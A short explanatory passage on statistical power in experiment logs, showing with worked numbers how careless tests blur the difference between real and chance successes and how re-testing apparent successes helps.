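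Readers would learn little from even a complete log of experiments if the tests were careless. If 5% of 1,000 ideas help, about 88 will pass careful tests, compared with 50 if none help, and that difference is easy to detect. With careless tests, about 58 will pass, which is hard to distinguish from 50 because chance alone shifts the count by about seven. Carefully re-testing each apparent success would distinguish the two cases with about 58 more tests instead of 1,000.
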